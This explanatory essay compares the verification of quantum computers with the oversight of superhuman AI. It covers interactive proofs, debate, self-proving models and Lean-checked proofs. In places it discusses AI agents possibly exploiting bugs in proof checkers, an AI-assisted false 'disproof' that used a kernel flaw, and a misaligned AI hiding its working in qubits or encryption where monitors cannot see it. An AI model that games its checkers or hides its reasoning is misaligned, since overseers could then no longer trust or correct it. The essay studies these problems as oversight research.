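# What the verification of quantum computers teaches about overseeing superhuman AI, and where the comparison fails

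## Checking a computer stronger than the checker

In theoretical computer science, the problem of verifying quantum computation is how someone with only an ordinary computer can tell whether a quantum computer has given the right answer. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are quantum-mechanical systems, and for some problems it appears to need exponentially fewer steps than any ordinary ("classical") machine. People want quantum computers for these problems, but nobody can check the answers by rerunning the calculations on a classical machine. Between 2008 and 2018, researchers found several ways to check them, with guarantees that hold even if the quantum computer's maker designed it to deceive. AI safety researchers face a similar problem, because AI models do more and more work that their supervisors cannot check line by line. Some researchers have wondered whether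 the quantum methods, or the ideas behind them, could help.

### The vocabulary

An interactive proof is a protocol in which a verifier questions one or more provers about a claim, then accepts or rejects it. The verifier is the weak, trusted party, such as a customer with a laptop. The prover is the powerful, untrusted party that makes the claim, such as a company that rents out a quantum computer.

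Sometimes a single message from the company is enough for the customer to check an answer without trusting it. If the company returns the prime factors of a 5,000-digit number, the customer can multiply them together and compare the product with the original number.

Questioning becomes useful when no such short certificate is available. Suppose the company claims that two networks of points joined by lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Checking this by brute force means trying exponentially many relabellings. The customer can instead flip a coin in private to choose one of the networks, shuffle its labels and ask the company which network the shuffled copy came from. If the networks are different, a company with enough computing power can answer correctly every time. If they are the same network with different labels, the copy reveals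 nothing about the coin flip, and the company can only guess. A false claim survives twenty rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

Completeness means that an honest prover can, with high probability, convince the verifier of a true claim. In the network example, the honest prover succeeds every time. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with small probability, whatever strategy it uses, including strategies nobody has thought of yet. *Interactive Proofs For Quantum Computations* (Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues, 2017) sets the probability of acceptance at two thirds or more for true claims and one third or less for false ones. Repeating the protocol drives these probabilities towards one and zero, so the exact thresholds hardly matter.

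Complexity theorists sort problems into classes. BQP contains the yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve with a small chance of error in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. One example is to decide whether a given quantum circuit's final measurement yields 1 almost always or almost never, when one of the two is guaranteed. IP contains the problems that a classical verifier can check by questioning one prover, including the network problem. MIP contains those that a classical verifier can check by questioning several provers that cannot communicate with each other. The verifier might ask one prover for a passage of a long proof and another for a single character of that passage, then check that the answers agree. An oracle is a function that anyone can query but whose workings are hidden.

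Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. BQP lies inside PSPACE, so every quantum computation already has an interactive proof. However, Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* that the protocol turns the quantum computation into an exponentially large sum and checks the sum by algebra, and that answering the verifier's questions about the sum takes far more power than a quantum computer has. A quantum computer could therefore solve a problem correctly and still be unable to prove its answer with this protocol. Checking one in practice requires a doubly efficient protocol, in which the verifier does little work and the honest prover does little more work than the computation itself requires.

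### Gottesman's question

Daniel Gottesman, a physicist at the Perimeter Institute in Ontario, asked at a conference in February 2004 whether a quantum computer can convince a sceptic with only a classical computer that its answer is right, according to *The Aaronson $25.00 Prize*. That October 2007 blog post by Scott Aaronson, a quantum complexity theorist, made the question well known. Stephen Wolfram, the software entrepreneur, had just paid an undergraduate 25,000 dollars for a proof about a very small computing machine. Wolfram doubted quantum mechanics, and therefore doubted that quantum computers could work. Aaronson offered 25 dollars for a proof that a quantum computer can always "show its work" to someone like Wolfram. Formally, the proof had to show that every problem in BQP has a protocol with a quantum polynomial-time prover and a classical polynomial-time verifier.

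Aaronson offered a second 25 dollars for an oracle relative to which some quantum computation provably has no such protocol. He asked for an oracle because, as he explained in the comments, an unconditional proof of impossibility would also prove that P, the class of problems a classical computer can solve in polynomial time, differs from PSPACE, and nobody knows how to prove that. (If the two were equal, the verifier could do the whole quantum computation without a prover.) He guessed that the protocols exist in the real world but fail relative to some oracles.

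Another strand came from the philosophy of science. Aharonov (2017), in slides for a conference talk, traces it to "a disturbing conversation" at the Radcliffe Institute, also in 2004. In *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?*, Aharonov and Vazirani (2012) explain that scientists usually test a theory by calculating what it predicts and comparing that with the result of an experiment, but nobody can do the calculation for large quantum systems. Describing n quantum particles can take 2ⁿ numbers, which at n = 500 is already more than the estimated number of particles in the universe. A quantum computer could do the calculation, but trusting its output would mean assuming that quantum mechanics holds for large systems, which is what the experiment is supposed to test. The theory's famous successes, some accurate to one part in 10¹², all concern systems simple enough to calculate.

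Aharonov and Vazirani's proposed solution starts from factoring. Nobody can predict the factors of a large number, but anyone can predict that they will multiply back to it. Aharonov and Vazirani wanted to generalise this into "interactive experiments", in which the experimenter runs a series of tests, chooses each one based on earlier results, and checks that the outcomes are consistent with one another. If the checks pass, the experimenter's confidence rests on them alone. A failure is less informative, since either someone prepared the system badly or the theory is wrong. In 2012 they did not know whether a purely classical experimenter could do this for all of quantum mechanics.

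Aharonov and colleagues imagine a company, Q-Wave, selling a 100-qubit quantum computer. The machine is too large to simulate, but today's classical computers can also factor any number it could, so Q-Wave can't use factoring to demonstrate that the machine is quantum. The customer wants protection against honest mistakes as well as fraud.

### Four versions of the problem

Researchers could not answer Gottesman's question as he had posed it, so they modified its setting. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Mantri, 2026) describes three modified settings in which the answer is yes, and the original setting, in which the question is still open.

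| Setting | Soundness holds against | Status for all of BQP |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier with a few qubits, one prover | Any prover, however powerful | Solved from 2008 |
| Classical verifier, two entangled provers | Any two provers that cannot communicate | Solved in 2012 |
| Classical verifier, one prover, a cryptographic assumption | Provers that cannot break the cryptography | Solved by Mahadev in 2018 |
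| Classical verifier, one prover, no assumption | Any prover, however powerful | Open |

In the first setting, the verifier owns a very small quantum computer. Aharonov, Ben-Or and Eban found a protocol for this setting in 2008 and gave two constructions. In the simpler one, the verifier has room for only a few qubits, so it uses the prover as untrusted storage during a long quantum computation. Before handing over a qubit, the verifier adds e check qubits in a known state and scrambles the whole bundle with a secret random operation. When the computation next needs that qubit, the verifier retrieves the bundle, unscrambles it, measures the check qubits, applies the next step and scrambles the bundle again. A prover that tampers with a bundle without knowing the secret goes undetected with probability at most 2⁻ᵉ. In the second construction, the prover carries out the steps itself on encoded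 qubits that it cannot read.

Broadbent, Fitzsimons and Kashefi independently reached a similar result in the same year by a different method. Aaronson, in *The QIS workshop*, counted Broadbent's results as a partial answer to his challenge. Aharonov and colleagues report that the original protocol had a flaw, and that Fitzsimons and Kashefi gave a protocol with a proof in 2012. In later protocols, the verifier only needs to measure one qubit at a time.

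A small trusted model that checks a large one is only a loose AI counterpart to this setting. The quantum protocol depends on the verifier's few qubits obeying the same exactly known rules as the prover's many, and nobody has such rules for AI models of different sizes.

In the other two solved settings, the verifier is purely classical. Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani showed in 2012 that a classical verifier can check any quantum computation by questioning two quantum computers that share entangled particles but cannot communicate. In 2018 Urmila Mahadev, then a graduate student at Berkeley, showed that a single quantum computer is enough if the verifier has a cryptographic secret that the quantum computer cannot work out. Her soundness guarantee assumes that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations whose answers carry small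 random errors. Quanta Magazine's *Graduate Student Solves Quantum Verification Problem* (2018) reports that she first tried to do without any assumption, and that Vazirani, her adviser, suggested cryptography after she had made no progress for a while.

Mahadev's result also answers a narrower question than the one Aharonov and Vazirani posed. In *The Quantum Wave in Computing*, a 2018 post on the Quantum Frontiers blog, the computer scientist Thomas Vidick points out that the protocol assumes quantum mechanics is correct and tests whether a device did the claimed calculation. The guarantee does not cover a device with powers beyond quantum mechanics.

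The last row of the table is for protocols that need no assumption. These exist for particular problems. Factoring is one, and Mantri lists several more, including recursive Fourier sampling, whose recursive structure lets the verifier check the prover's answers level by level. No such protocol is known for BQP as a whole, and a result from September 2026 partly explains why. *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Bouland, Huang and colleagues, 2026) constructs an oracle relative to which some problems in BQP have no interactive proof, even with an all-powerful prover. A result relativises if it still holds when every party has access to the same arbitrary oracle, so any assumption-free protocol for all of BQP must rest on an argument that does not relativise.

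Their hard problem is Forrelation, which is deciding whether one black-box function is correlated with the Fourier transform of another. A quantum computer needs only a few queries. A classical verifier that makes polynomially many queries and exchanges polynomially many bits with a prover can barely tell the two cases apart, whatever the prover does. Aaronson had offered his second 25 dollars for this kind of oracle, and as late as April 2026 he and colleagues still described the question as wide open. The idea behind the first version of the proof came from an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the human authors then verified, simplified and developed the argument. In November, *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Oral and Podder, 2026) extended the result to quantum algorithms that never err.

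The last row may still be achievable. Shamir's theorem is true even though it fails relative to some oracles. The oracle rules out only proofs that treat the computation as a black box, and this limit on black-box proofs matters a good deal for AI.

### The AI version, and who compares the two

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks their supervisors cannot fully check unaided. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a language model that drafts long legal contracts. Training it requires judging whether each draft is good, but having a lawyer read every clause of every draft costs far too much. The trainers therefore want a procedure that can catch a bad contract using only a few human judgements.

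The roles carry over easily, with the model as the prover and a person or a weaker, trusted model as the verifier. The demand for double efficiency also carries over, because an AI model, like a quantum computer, is powerful but limited and can't follow a protocol that requires an all-powerful prover. The computation carries over less well. A quantum circuit has a complete mathematical description, but whether a contract clause is acceptable depends on a lawyer's opinion, which Chen and colleagues model as an oracle.

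The best-known proposal in this area is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, who decides which is right. The hope is that a convincing lie is harder to tell than to expose.

Several people have worked in both fields. Aaronson, for example, spent two years on leave at OpenAI. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he gave to a workshop of the UK's AI institute in October 2025 and published that December, he recalls that in 2022 the company's alignment team was most excited about debate. The team asked him whether three well-known theorems could show how a weak but trustworthy verifier might force a powerful, untrustworthy AI to tell the truth. The first was IP = PSPACE. The second was MIP = NEXP, which shows that a verifier can check even problems with exponentially long solutions by questioning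 provers who can't communicate with each other. The third was the PCP theorem, which shows that anyone can rewrite a proof so that a reader who checks a few places will probably notice if it is wrong. Aaronson saw an obvious obstacle, because all three theorems need a mathematical statement to verify, but he remained hopeful.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, quoted by Chen and colleagues, holds that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because the team treats human judgement as an oracle in the computation. By that standard, Mahadev's protocol does not carry over to AI safety as it stands, because, as Bouland and colleagues note, both the hardness of LWE and the quantum problem her protocol starts from depend on there being no arbitrary oracle.

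The two fields also share cryptographers. Yael Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote *How to Avoid Debate*, also works on quantum verification. The notes *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation* describe a 2025 protocol by Gunn, Kalai, Natarajan and Villányi that builds on Mahadev's and makes the verifier's work grow far more slowly than the quantum circuit it checks. According to Quanta Magazine, Christiano worked with Mahadev and Vazirani in 2016, two years before the debate paper, on the technique that later became the core of Mahadev's protocol.

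These people have mostly commented on one piece of the comparison at a time. The sections below combine their separate remarks into a full comparison, which should not be attributed to any one of them.

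## Precise specifications and what an accepted answer certifies

A specification is a statement whose truth is fixed before anyone answers. "This 5,000-digit number has a prime factor below one million" is a specification because it is true or false before any computer works on it. "This is a good contract" becomes one only after somebody settles what makes a contract good. Soundness, the guarantee that no prover can get a false claim accepted, requires a specification because without one there is no fact about which claims are false.

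### From a circuit to small checks

A quantum circuit is a list of gates, each an operation on one or two qubits. Every gate has an exact mathematical description, so the claim that a circuit's final measurement will almost always yield 1 is a precise specification, even when nobody can calculate whether it is true. The verifier can also break the claim into pieces. Given a record of the qubits' state after every gate, it would only need to check that the record starts correctly, each entry follows from the one before, and the last entry gives the claimed result.

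In the protocol of Aaronson and colleagues, the proof is a record of this kind, an exponentially long table describing each state. After a gate on two qubits, each number in the new state depends on at most four numbers in the old one. The verifier can therefore pick a number in the table, recompute it from the earlier ones, and reject if the two values differ. It samples numbers according to the probabilities in the state itself, so most checks fall where errors matter. If the table differs noticeably from the true run, a polynomial number of these checks will almost certainly detect the error.

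No machine could write out such a table. The Feynman–Kitaev construction instead stores the whole record in a single quantum state, which a quantum computer can prepare.

### One qubit and one gate

Suppose a qubit starts as 0 and the circuit's only gate is NOT, which swaps 0 and 1. The prover claims that the qubit ends as 1. To prove it, the prover adds a second qubit that acts as a clock, with the readings "before" and "after", and prepares the history state:

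(|0⟩|before⟩ + |1⟩|after⟩) / √2

Here |0⟩ means a qubit in state 0, and the plus sign means a superposition of the two cases. Measuring both qubits gives "before" and 0 half the time, and "after" and 1 the other half.

The verifier tests the state with three penalties. Physicists call them energy terms, because their sum is the energy of a small physical system.

- The start term is the probability of finding the clock at "before" and the working qubit at 1.
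- The end term is the probability of finding the clock at "after" and the working qubit at 0.
- The step term checks the gate. For a gate U, it is the operator ½(I − U⊗|after⟩⟨before| − U†⊗|before⟩⟨after|), where I leaves everything unchanged and U† undoes U.

If the prover sends (|a⟩|before⟩ + |b⟩|after⟩)/√2, the step term is ¼‖b − Ua‖², a quarter of the squared distance between the state the prover supplied and the state the gate should have produced. With a = |0⟩ and a NOT gate, the correct b = |1⟩ gives a penalty of 0 and the wrong b = |0⟩ gives a penalty of ½. The verifier can measure this penalty without knowing a or b. For a NOT gate, it measures whether each qubit is in the state |0⟩ + |1⟩ or |0⟩ − |1⟩, and the penalty is the probability that the two results differ.

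The history state above has a total penalty of zero, so the honest prover always passes. Soundness concerns false claims, such as the claim that the qubit still ends as 1 when a gate that does nothing replaces NOT. An accurate history, 0 and then 0, has a penalty of ½ on the end term, while a false history, 0 and then 1, has a penalty of ½ on the step term. The prover can lower the total by spreading the error over several terms, but no state has a total below 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. A verifier that tests one of the three terms at random therefore catches the lie about one time in ten. With a hundred fresh copies, the prover's chance of passing every test is less than one in 25,000.

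A circuit with m gates needs a clock with m + 1 readings and one step term for each gate. The minimum penalty for a false claim shrinks only polynomially as m grows, so the number of repetitions stays manageable. Mahadev's protocol starts from the same kind of energy problem and uses cryptography to make the prover do the measuring.

The verifier has to know what each gate should do, because the gate's operation U appears in the step term, but it doesn't have to know what the whole circuit does.

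### "This AI will do what I want"

Aaronson objects to using theorems such as IP = PSPACE for AI because nobody can write down the equivalent of U. He asks how anyone would formalise the claim that an AI "will be nice and will do what I want", and suspects that doing so is about 90% of the problem. Sevilla and Moreno (2019) had made a similar point in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*. They wrote that quantum computing had so far only sped up the solution of problems that somebody had already formalised, and that there was no agreed formalisation of the alignment problem as a whole.

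Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give the most ambitious reply in *Provably safe systems*. They want powerful AI systems to supply a machine-checkable proof of safety with any code they write, and they want hardware that runs only code with such a proof. They argue that even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof takes little computation. One checker, for the Metamath system, is 300 lines of Python. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI.

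Tegmark and Omohundro set aside requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" and propose starting with easier ones, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. This is a reasonable start, and better computer security would be useful whatever happens with the rest of the programme. But it doesn't answer Aaronson's objection, which applies even to the easy example. An attacker who persuades an employee to reveal a password has valid credentials, so the break-in satisfies the specification.

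Aaronson's objection is weaker when the task comes with a specification, and AI systems did a great deal of such work in 2026.

### Mathematics that a computer can check

A formal proof is checked down to the basic rules of logic, which in practice requires a computer. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Thomas Hales, 2026). Formal proofs used to be very slow to write. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and runs to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in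 11 days.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read. A day later the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified it as correct, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things:

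- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several others written by different people in different programming languages.

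Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that every file compiled, that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independent checker called nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations they depend on. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. It also passed on Rubinstein's computers, with six different checkers, and on those of Andrew Sutherland at MIT.

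In the vocabulary of interactive proofs, Claude and Alpöge are the prover and the checking software is the verifier. The whole proof fits in one message, like the factors a company returns for a number, so no questioning is needed. Nobody has to trust Anthropic or know how Claude found the proof.

Nobody has to understand the proof either. Mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein has been writing a human-readable guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered statements, none of which it proves outright.

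Only some of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on 6 October had this protection. The manuscripts, written by an internal model, reported progress on 372 problems. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did.

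This is weak statistical evidence for formal checking. There was really only one error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so it could easily have appeared among those by chance. The better reason to value the code is that a sign error in a step of a Lean proof normally stops the proof from compiling.

### What the checker leaves to trust

A correct Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement. The Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The definition still compiles, but this mistake is harmless because no proof of a false statement would compile. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove than intended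 is more dangerous, because a valid proof exists and every checker will accept it.

Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, the Xena Project found around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, so this was not deception. Still, a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have concluded that its main theorem had been checked.

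Comparing the two statements can take a lot of work. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof is famously long. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was in a much better position because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the formal statement more than a year before there was a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have tailored it to their proof.

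We also have to trust the checking program. Lean sends every proof through a small component called the kernel, and a bug there can let a false theorem through, as happened in July 2026. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The "disproof" exploited a missing check in the kernel. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Once someone had reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

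Some people began to worry that AI agents would look for bugs in proof checkers when a real proof was too hard. Joachim Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent try this without being asked to. He still set out to build con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof assumes standard set theory is consistent, and that bugs could remain in the software that compiles and runs the checker. A verified translation of the checker into another programming language guards against those bugs, since the two versions are unlikely to share one.

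Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its consistency, under Breitner's close supervision. So Claude's checker helped to certify a theorem that Claude had proved. This would be alarming if con-leche were the only checker, but Lean's official kernel checked its consistency proof, and checkers from unrelated developers also accepted the Riemann proof. Similarly, a customer who wants to check a quantum computer needs some trusted equipment, even if it is only a laptop.

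### Models that prove their own answers

Most AI output does not come with a Lean proof. In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed self-proving models, which are trained to convince a fixed verifier that each answer they give is correct. The people who set up the task write the verifier by hand and prove it sound.

Their demonstration used a small language model that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. As proof, the model supplies two integers, 1 and −1, such that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier checks that the equation holds and that 53 divides both inputs. The equation implies that any number dividing both 212 and 159 also divides 53, so no common divisor can be larger. A model that answered 1 could not supply a valid proof, because any sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

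Training on examples of accepted proofs produced a model that could prove its answer about 60% of the time. Adding the intermediate steps of the calculation to the examples raised the figure above 95%. These percentages measure completeness, averaged over typical inputs. Soundness is perfect for every input and every model, so when the model fails, the user gets a rejected answer and is never misled.

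*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most related work uses verification only during training, or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. A verifier checks every answer a self-proving model gives. However, somebody must first design a sound verifier for the task. One has existed for centuries for greatest common divisors, but none exists for legal contracts.

Training a model to give checkable answers can make its answers worse. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this by splitting the work between two models. The solver answers the question and is not trained further. The translator must put the solver's solution into a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. A system can then fail at some problems and still give sound, checkable proofs for others. But the verifier in these games estimates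 how likely a solution is to be correct. If it is a trained model, it lacks the guarantee that the hand-written verifier for divisors has.

### A right answer, a stated model and good behaviour

People who want to verify an AI system may have any of three claims in mind.

| Claim | What can certify it now | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | A Lean proof, or a self-proving model's proof | How the system behaves on other tasks |
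| A stated model produced the answer | A cryptographic or interactive proof that the model was run | Whether the answer is right |
| The system behaves well elsewhere | No known protocol for present AI models | |

In quantum verification, the claim that the answer is right is usually equivalent to the claim that the machine ran the stated circuit, because the question was what the circuit outputs. For AI, the two claims differ. Someone who asks a language model to draft a contract wants a good contract, and knowing that a particular network produced the draft doesn't establish that it is good.

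A neural network is a long series of additions and multiplications, so "this network gives this output on this input" is as exact a specification as any claim about a quantum circuit. Proofs of such claims already exist. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a prototype for reward models, which score another model's answers during training. A company that runs a reward model for its customers also proves that it used the stated model with the stated weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. This protects customers against a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but not against a reward model that gives bad answers high scores, because the proof certifies only that the stated model produced those scores.

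Even the claim about the run needs careful wording, because neural networks calculate with rounded numbers, while most proof systems require exact arithmetic. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* that existing systems certify a particular rounded version of the calculation, but do not directly certify how close the result is to the exact one. Their protocol proves that a claimed output lies within a chosen distance Δ of the exact output.

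The protocol works backwards through the layers of the calculation, replacing a claim about each layer with a claim about the layer before it, until only the input is left to check. The prover and verifier both round their numbers, so each check has to allow a small error, and a dishonest prover could try to hide part of a big error in each allowance. Das and colleagues therefore set the allowances starting from the input end, so that an output error larger than Δ will almost certainly exceed one of them. The protocol is doubly efficient. For circuits with a regular enough layout, the verifier's work grows with the size of the input and the number of layers, but only very slowly with the total number of operations.

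The claim that a system behaves well elsewhere is harder to verify, even when it can be stated formally. For example, the claim that a network never produces a particular forbidden output is precise, but it covers exponentially many inputs. Aaronson notes that deciding whether any input triggers a given output is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Shamir's theorem supplies an interactive proof for the claim, but once again the honest prover may need far more computing power than it has.

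Paul Christiano has asked whether short proofs might exist for some claims of this kind. He considers networks that take 2n bits and output n numbers, and counts an input as bad if all n outputs are negative. In a random network, each of the 2²ⁿ inputs has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being bad, so about 2ⁿ of them should be bad. It would be an enormous coincidence for a random network to have none. Christiano conjectures that any network with no bad inputs has a short certificate that distinguishes it from random ones with about 99% confidence. Aaronson is sceptical because he thinks such a network might typically avoid bad inputs for some inscrutable reason that no short proof could capture. Even with a proof of the conjecture, people would still have to define "bad" for a real AI system.

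Quantum computing's customers mostly don't need to know whether the machine would cheat on other questions, because they buy answers and can check each one as it arrives. Overseeing an AI agent is much harder, because the agent also sends messages, edits files and runs programs. A correct proof in Lean, for example, could arrive in a file that deletes the reader's data when compiled. The Xena Project's author compiled Anthropic's Fermat proof inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, for this reason. For the Riemann proof, the checkers read an exported copy that contained no code to run.

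### When the AI uses a quantum computer

Overseeing AI could one day involve quantum computers directly, if an AI system hands part of its work to one. Sevilla and Moreno point out that nobody can efficiently read a quantum computer's state while it is running, because measuring the qubits disturbs them and nobody can copy them first. Overseers could see the quantum calculation's inputs and outputs, but a safeguard that relied on watching the AI's internal workings would miss the steps in between. An AI that encrypted its working for no obvious reason would look suspicious, but one that kept information in qubits could say it did so for speed.

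In 2019, Sevilla and Moreno did not think this mattered much for alignment research, partly because a misaligned AI could hide its plans more easily with ordinary encryption. Protocols like Mahadev's would cover part of the blind spot, since they could show that the quantum computer had run the circuit the AI declared, but not what the AI was using it for.

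## Soundness against every strategy, and tests that lack it

A precise claim gives the verifier something to check, and soundness determines how much an accepted claim is worth. For a verifier V and a small error ε, the condition is:

For every false claim x and every prover P*, Pr[V accepts x after questioning P*] ≤ ε.

The designers fix V, and can publish it in full, before anyone chooses P*, so a single verifier has to withstand every prover, including those whose builders have studied it. If the order were reversed, the condition would require only that each prover be caught by some verifier, possibly a different one for each, which is almost no protection. Someone who knows that a particular quantum computer always gets its seventh qubit wrong can write a test for that fault, but a machine with a different fault will pass.

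In this definition, a prover is any rule for choosing the next message from the messages so far. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) write the same condition in *Neural Interactive Proofs* with the words "for any prover". A machine with a loose wire, a program with a bug, and a machine built to deceive all follow such rules. The bound covers all of them, so the verifier doesn't need to know what the prover wants or whether it knows that its claim is false. This is attractive for AI, where people often disagree about whether models have motives at all.

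The error ε limits how often the verifier accepts a false claim, not the share of accepted claims that are false. If a company makes only false claims, a small ε means the verifier will accept very few of them, but every claim it does accept will be false.

### Checking a matrix product

In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check that shows all this without quantum mechanics. Suppose a customer pays a company to multiply two n × n matrices, A and B, and the company returns a matrix C. Multiplying the matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. To check C, the customer flips n coins to make a random vector r of 0s and 1s, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares the product with Cr. If they differ, C is wrong. The check requires three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, each taking about n² steps.

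Suppose C is wrong. Then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr equals d·rⱼ + s, where s depends only on the other coins. If the customer flips coin j last, s is already fixed, so entry i will be s if the coin gives 0 and s + d if it gives 1. These two numbers differ, so at most one is zero. The test therefore detects the error with probability at least one half.

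Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the company returns 51 for the bottom right entry of the product, which should be 50. Of the four possible choices of r, (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it. A company that knew the customer would pick (1, 0) could write anything in the second column, so the customer must choose r after receiving C.

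Forty independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a wrong C to at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. For n = 10,000, they take around 12 billion steps, compared with a trillion for the multiplication. The bound does not depend on how C came to be wrong.

Some random checks are much weaker than Freivalds'. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of an organiser who checks an AI-written conference schedule by picking one of its J requirements at random. A schedule that breaks a requirement fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever arguments the model produces for it. That is a soundness guarantee, but if only one requirement out of 200 is broken, the organiser has to check 100 of them to have an even chance of finding it. Freivalds' check has an even chance of exposing a single wrong entry among 100 million, because multiplying by r combines every entry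 of a row into one number.

### Cross-entropy scores and how to fake them

The best-known experiments in quantum computing used a much weaker test. In random circuit sampling, a quantum computer runs a randomly chosen circuit many times and returns a string of bits each time. A perfect machine would produce some strings more often than others. The linear cross-entropy score averages the probabilities that a perfect machine would give to the returned strings, multiplies the average by 2ⁿ for n qubits, and subtracts 1. Perfect sampling scores about 1, and strings picked uniformly at random score about 0.

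In 2019 Google's 53-qubit processor produced its samples in 200 seconds, and the best available estimate for a classical computer was 10,000 years. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, point out that this estimate was for one particular algorithm. Researchers soon found better classical strategies. They cut the estimate to two and a half days on a supercomputer, then did the sampling in days, hours and finally minutes on graphics processors, and eventually produced better samples than the experiment in less time.

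Computing the score requires simulating the circuit to find a perfect machine's probabilities, so for the hardest circuits experimenters have to extrapolate from easier ones. A program might also score well without running or simulating the circuit, because a high score only requires likely strings. *Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking in Shallow Quantum Circuits* (2020) gives an algorithm that does this for some circuits with few layers.

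However, *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking* (Aaronson and Gunn, 2019) proves that no efficient classical algorithm can fake the score if a certain conjecture holds. The conjecture is that nobody can efficiently estimate the probability of a given output even slightly better than by always guessing 1/2ⁿ. The theorem covers every efficient classical strategy, but the conjecture is strong, and Qiu and colleagues note that it fails for shallow circuits.

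Later experiments tried to make the answer easier to check. A peaked circuit produces one string far more often than any other, and only the circuit's designer knows which. In October 2025, *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* reported such a test on Quantinuum's 56-qubit H2 processor. The largest circuits were estimated to take years to run classically. Six months later, *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits* (Kremer and Dupuis, 2026) showed how to find the string efficiently on classical hardware. The original team had called its advantage "heuristic" and had not claimed that simulation was impossible.

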